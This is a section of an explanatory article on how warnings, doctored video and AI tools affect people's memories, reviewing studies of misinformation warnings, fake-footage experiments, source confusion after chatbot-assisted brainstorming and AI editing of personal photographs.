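The general warning probably failed because people did not know which details it applied to. Students noticed only 38% of the discrepancies between the slides and the descriptions. When students given the general warning missed a discrepancy, they got fewer than half of the answers right, which is worse than guessing.

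The label in the photograph study, "AI-enhanced image", contained even less information than this general warning, because it did not mention errors. People would learn from a label like Higham's red print that AI had changed the woman's expression. Blank and Launay point out that specific warnings are rarely practical for witnesses, since investigators usually don't know which details are false. They may be more practical for photographs, because editing software could record every change it makes and a phone could display that record with the picture.

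Warnings may be less effective when misinformation is repeated. Loftus and colleagues cite research in which a warning given after the misinformation worked if people had encountered the false detail once, but not several times. The generative chatbot often repeated false details, so the errors it caused might be harder to undo than those caused by a survey. However, a later study found that warnings could work after either one or several exposures. None of the Media Lab experiments tested a warning.

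When a false claim is part of the first account people hear, they often keep relying on it after learning that it was wrong. This applies less to someone who saw the real picture first than to someone who saw only the edited one. Explaining why the claim was wrong seems to help.

### Do the results extend to personal memories?

The balloon-ride experiment showed that fakes can affect people's beliefs about their own lives, and fake video can do this too. In 2009, Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade had people play a card game and then showed them doctored footage suggesting that they had cheated. Many came to believe they had, and some signed false statements and supplied invented details. The experiment did not measure memory directly, so it could not distinguish false memory from compliance. Follow-up studies that did measure memory found that such footage can distort it too.

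People also lose track of where their recent ideas came from, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each solution. Participants alternated between working alone and using a chatbot at both stages. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had not worked on, and said whether each idea and sentence had come from themselves or from AI.

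People were most accurate about work they had done alone. Compared with that, the odds of correctly identifying the source of an idea were 95% lower if AI had helped with the idea but not the sentence, and 86% lower if it had helped only with the sentence. A 95% drop in odds means a smaller drop in accuracy. For example, if people had been right 95% of the time about their unaided work, it would mean being right about 49% of the time. Using AI for both stages caused less confusion about ideas than using it for only one. People also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

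This is good evidence that source errors are common in ordinary work with a chatbot. It doesn't show that AI causes more of them than a human partner would, because the experiment had no human partners. Forgetting who thought of an idea is also a milder error than remembering an event that never happened.

People who edit their own photographs know more than the participants in the photograph study did, because they lived through the event and chose the changes. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 Australians to each bring three meaningful photographs, about one, five and ten years old. They edited the photographs with an AI tool while thinking aloud, guided by questions about how they had felt, how they would share or display the picture, and whether changes would make it match their memory better. The researchers then interviewed them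 about the results.

Participants cared more about whether a picture matched their experience of the day, which the researchers call "felt memory", than about whether it was factually accurate. They treated faces as off limits, accepted some plausible changes to bodies and clothes, and changed surroundings freely. They reconstructed older photographs slightly more, but 12 people are too few to show whether this holds beyond the group.

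In the photograph study, false answers were also more common after edits to the surroundings, so such edits are not necessarily safe for memory, though they may be safe for someone's sense of identity.

Wu and colleagues warn that editing could shift people's recollections, but they did not test anyone's memory. Their participants knew exactly what they had changed, while no label in the photograph study gave people that much detail. Wu's participants may no longer remember the changes when they open the picture again in ten years. After a week, Zindulka's participants were already losing track of which ideas were their own.
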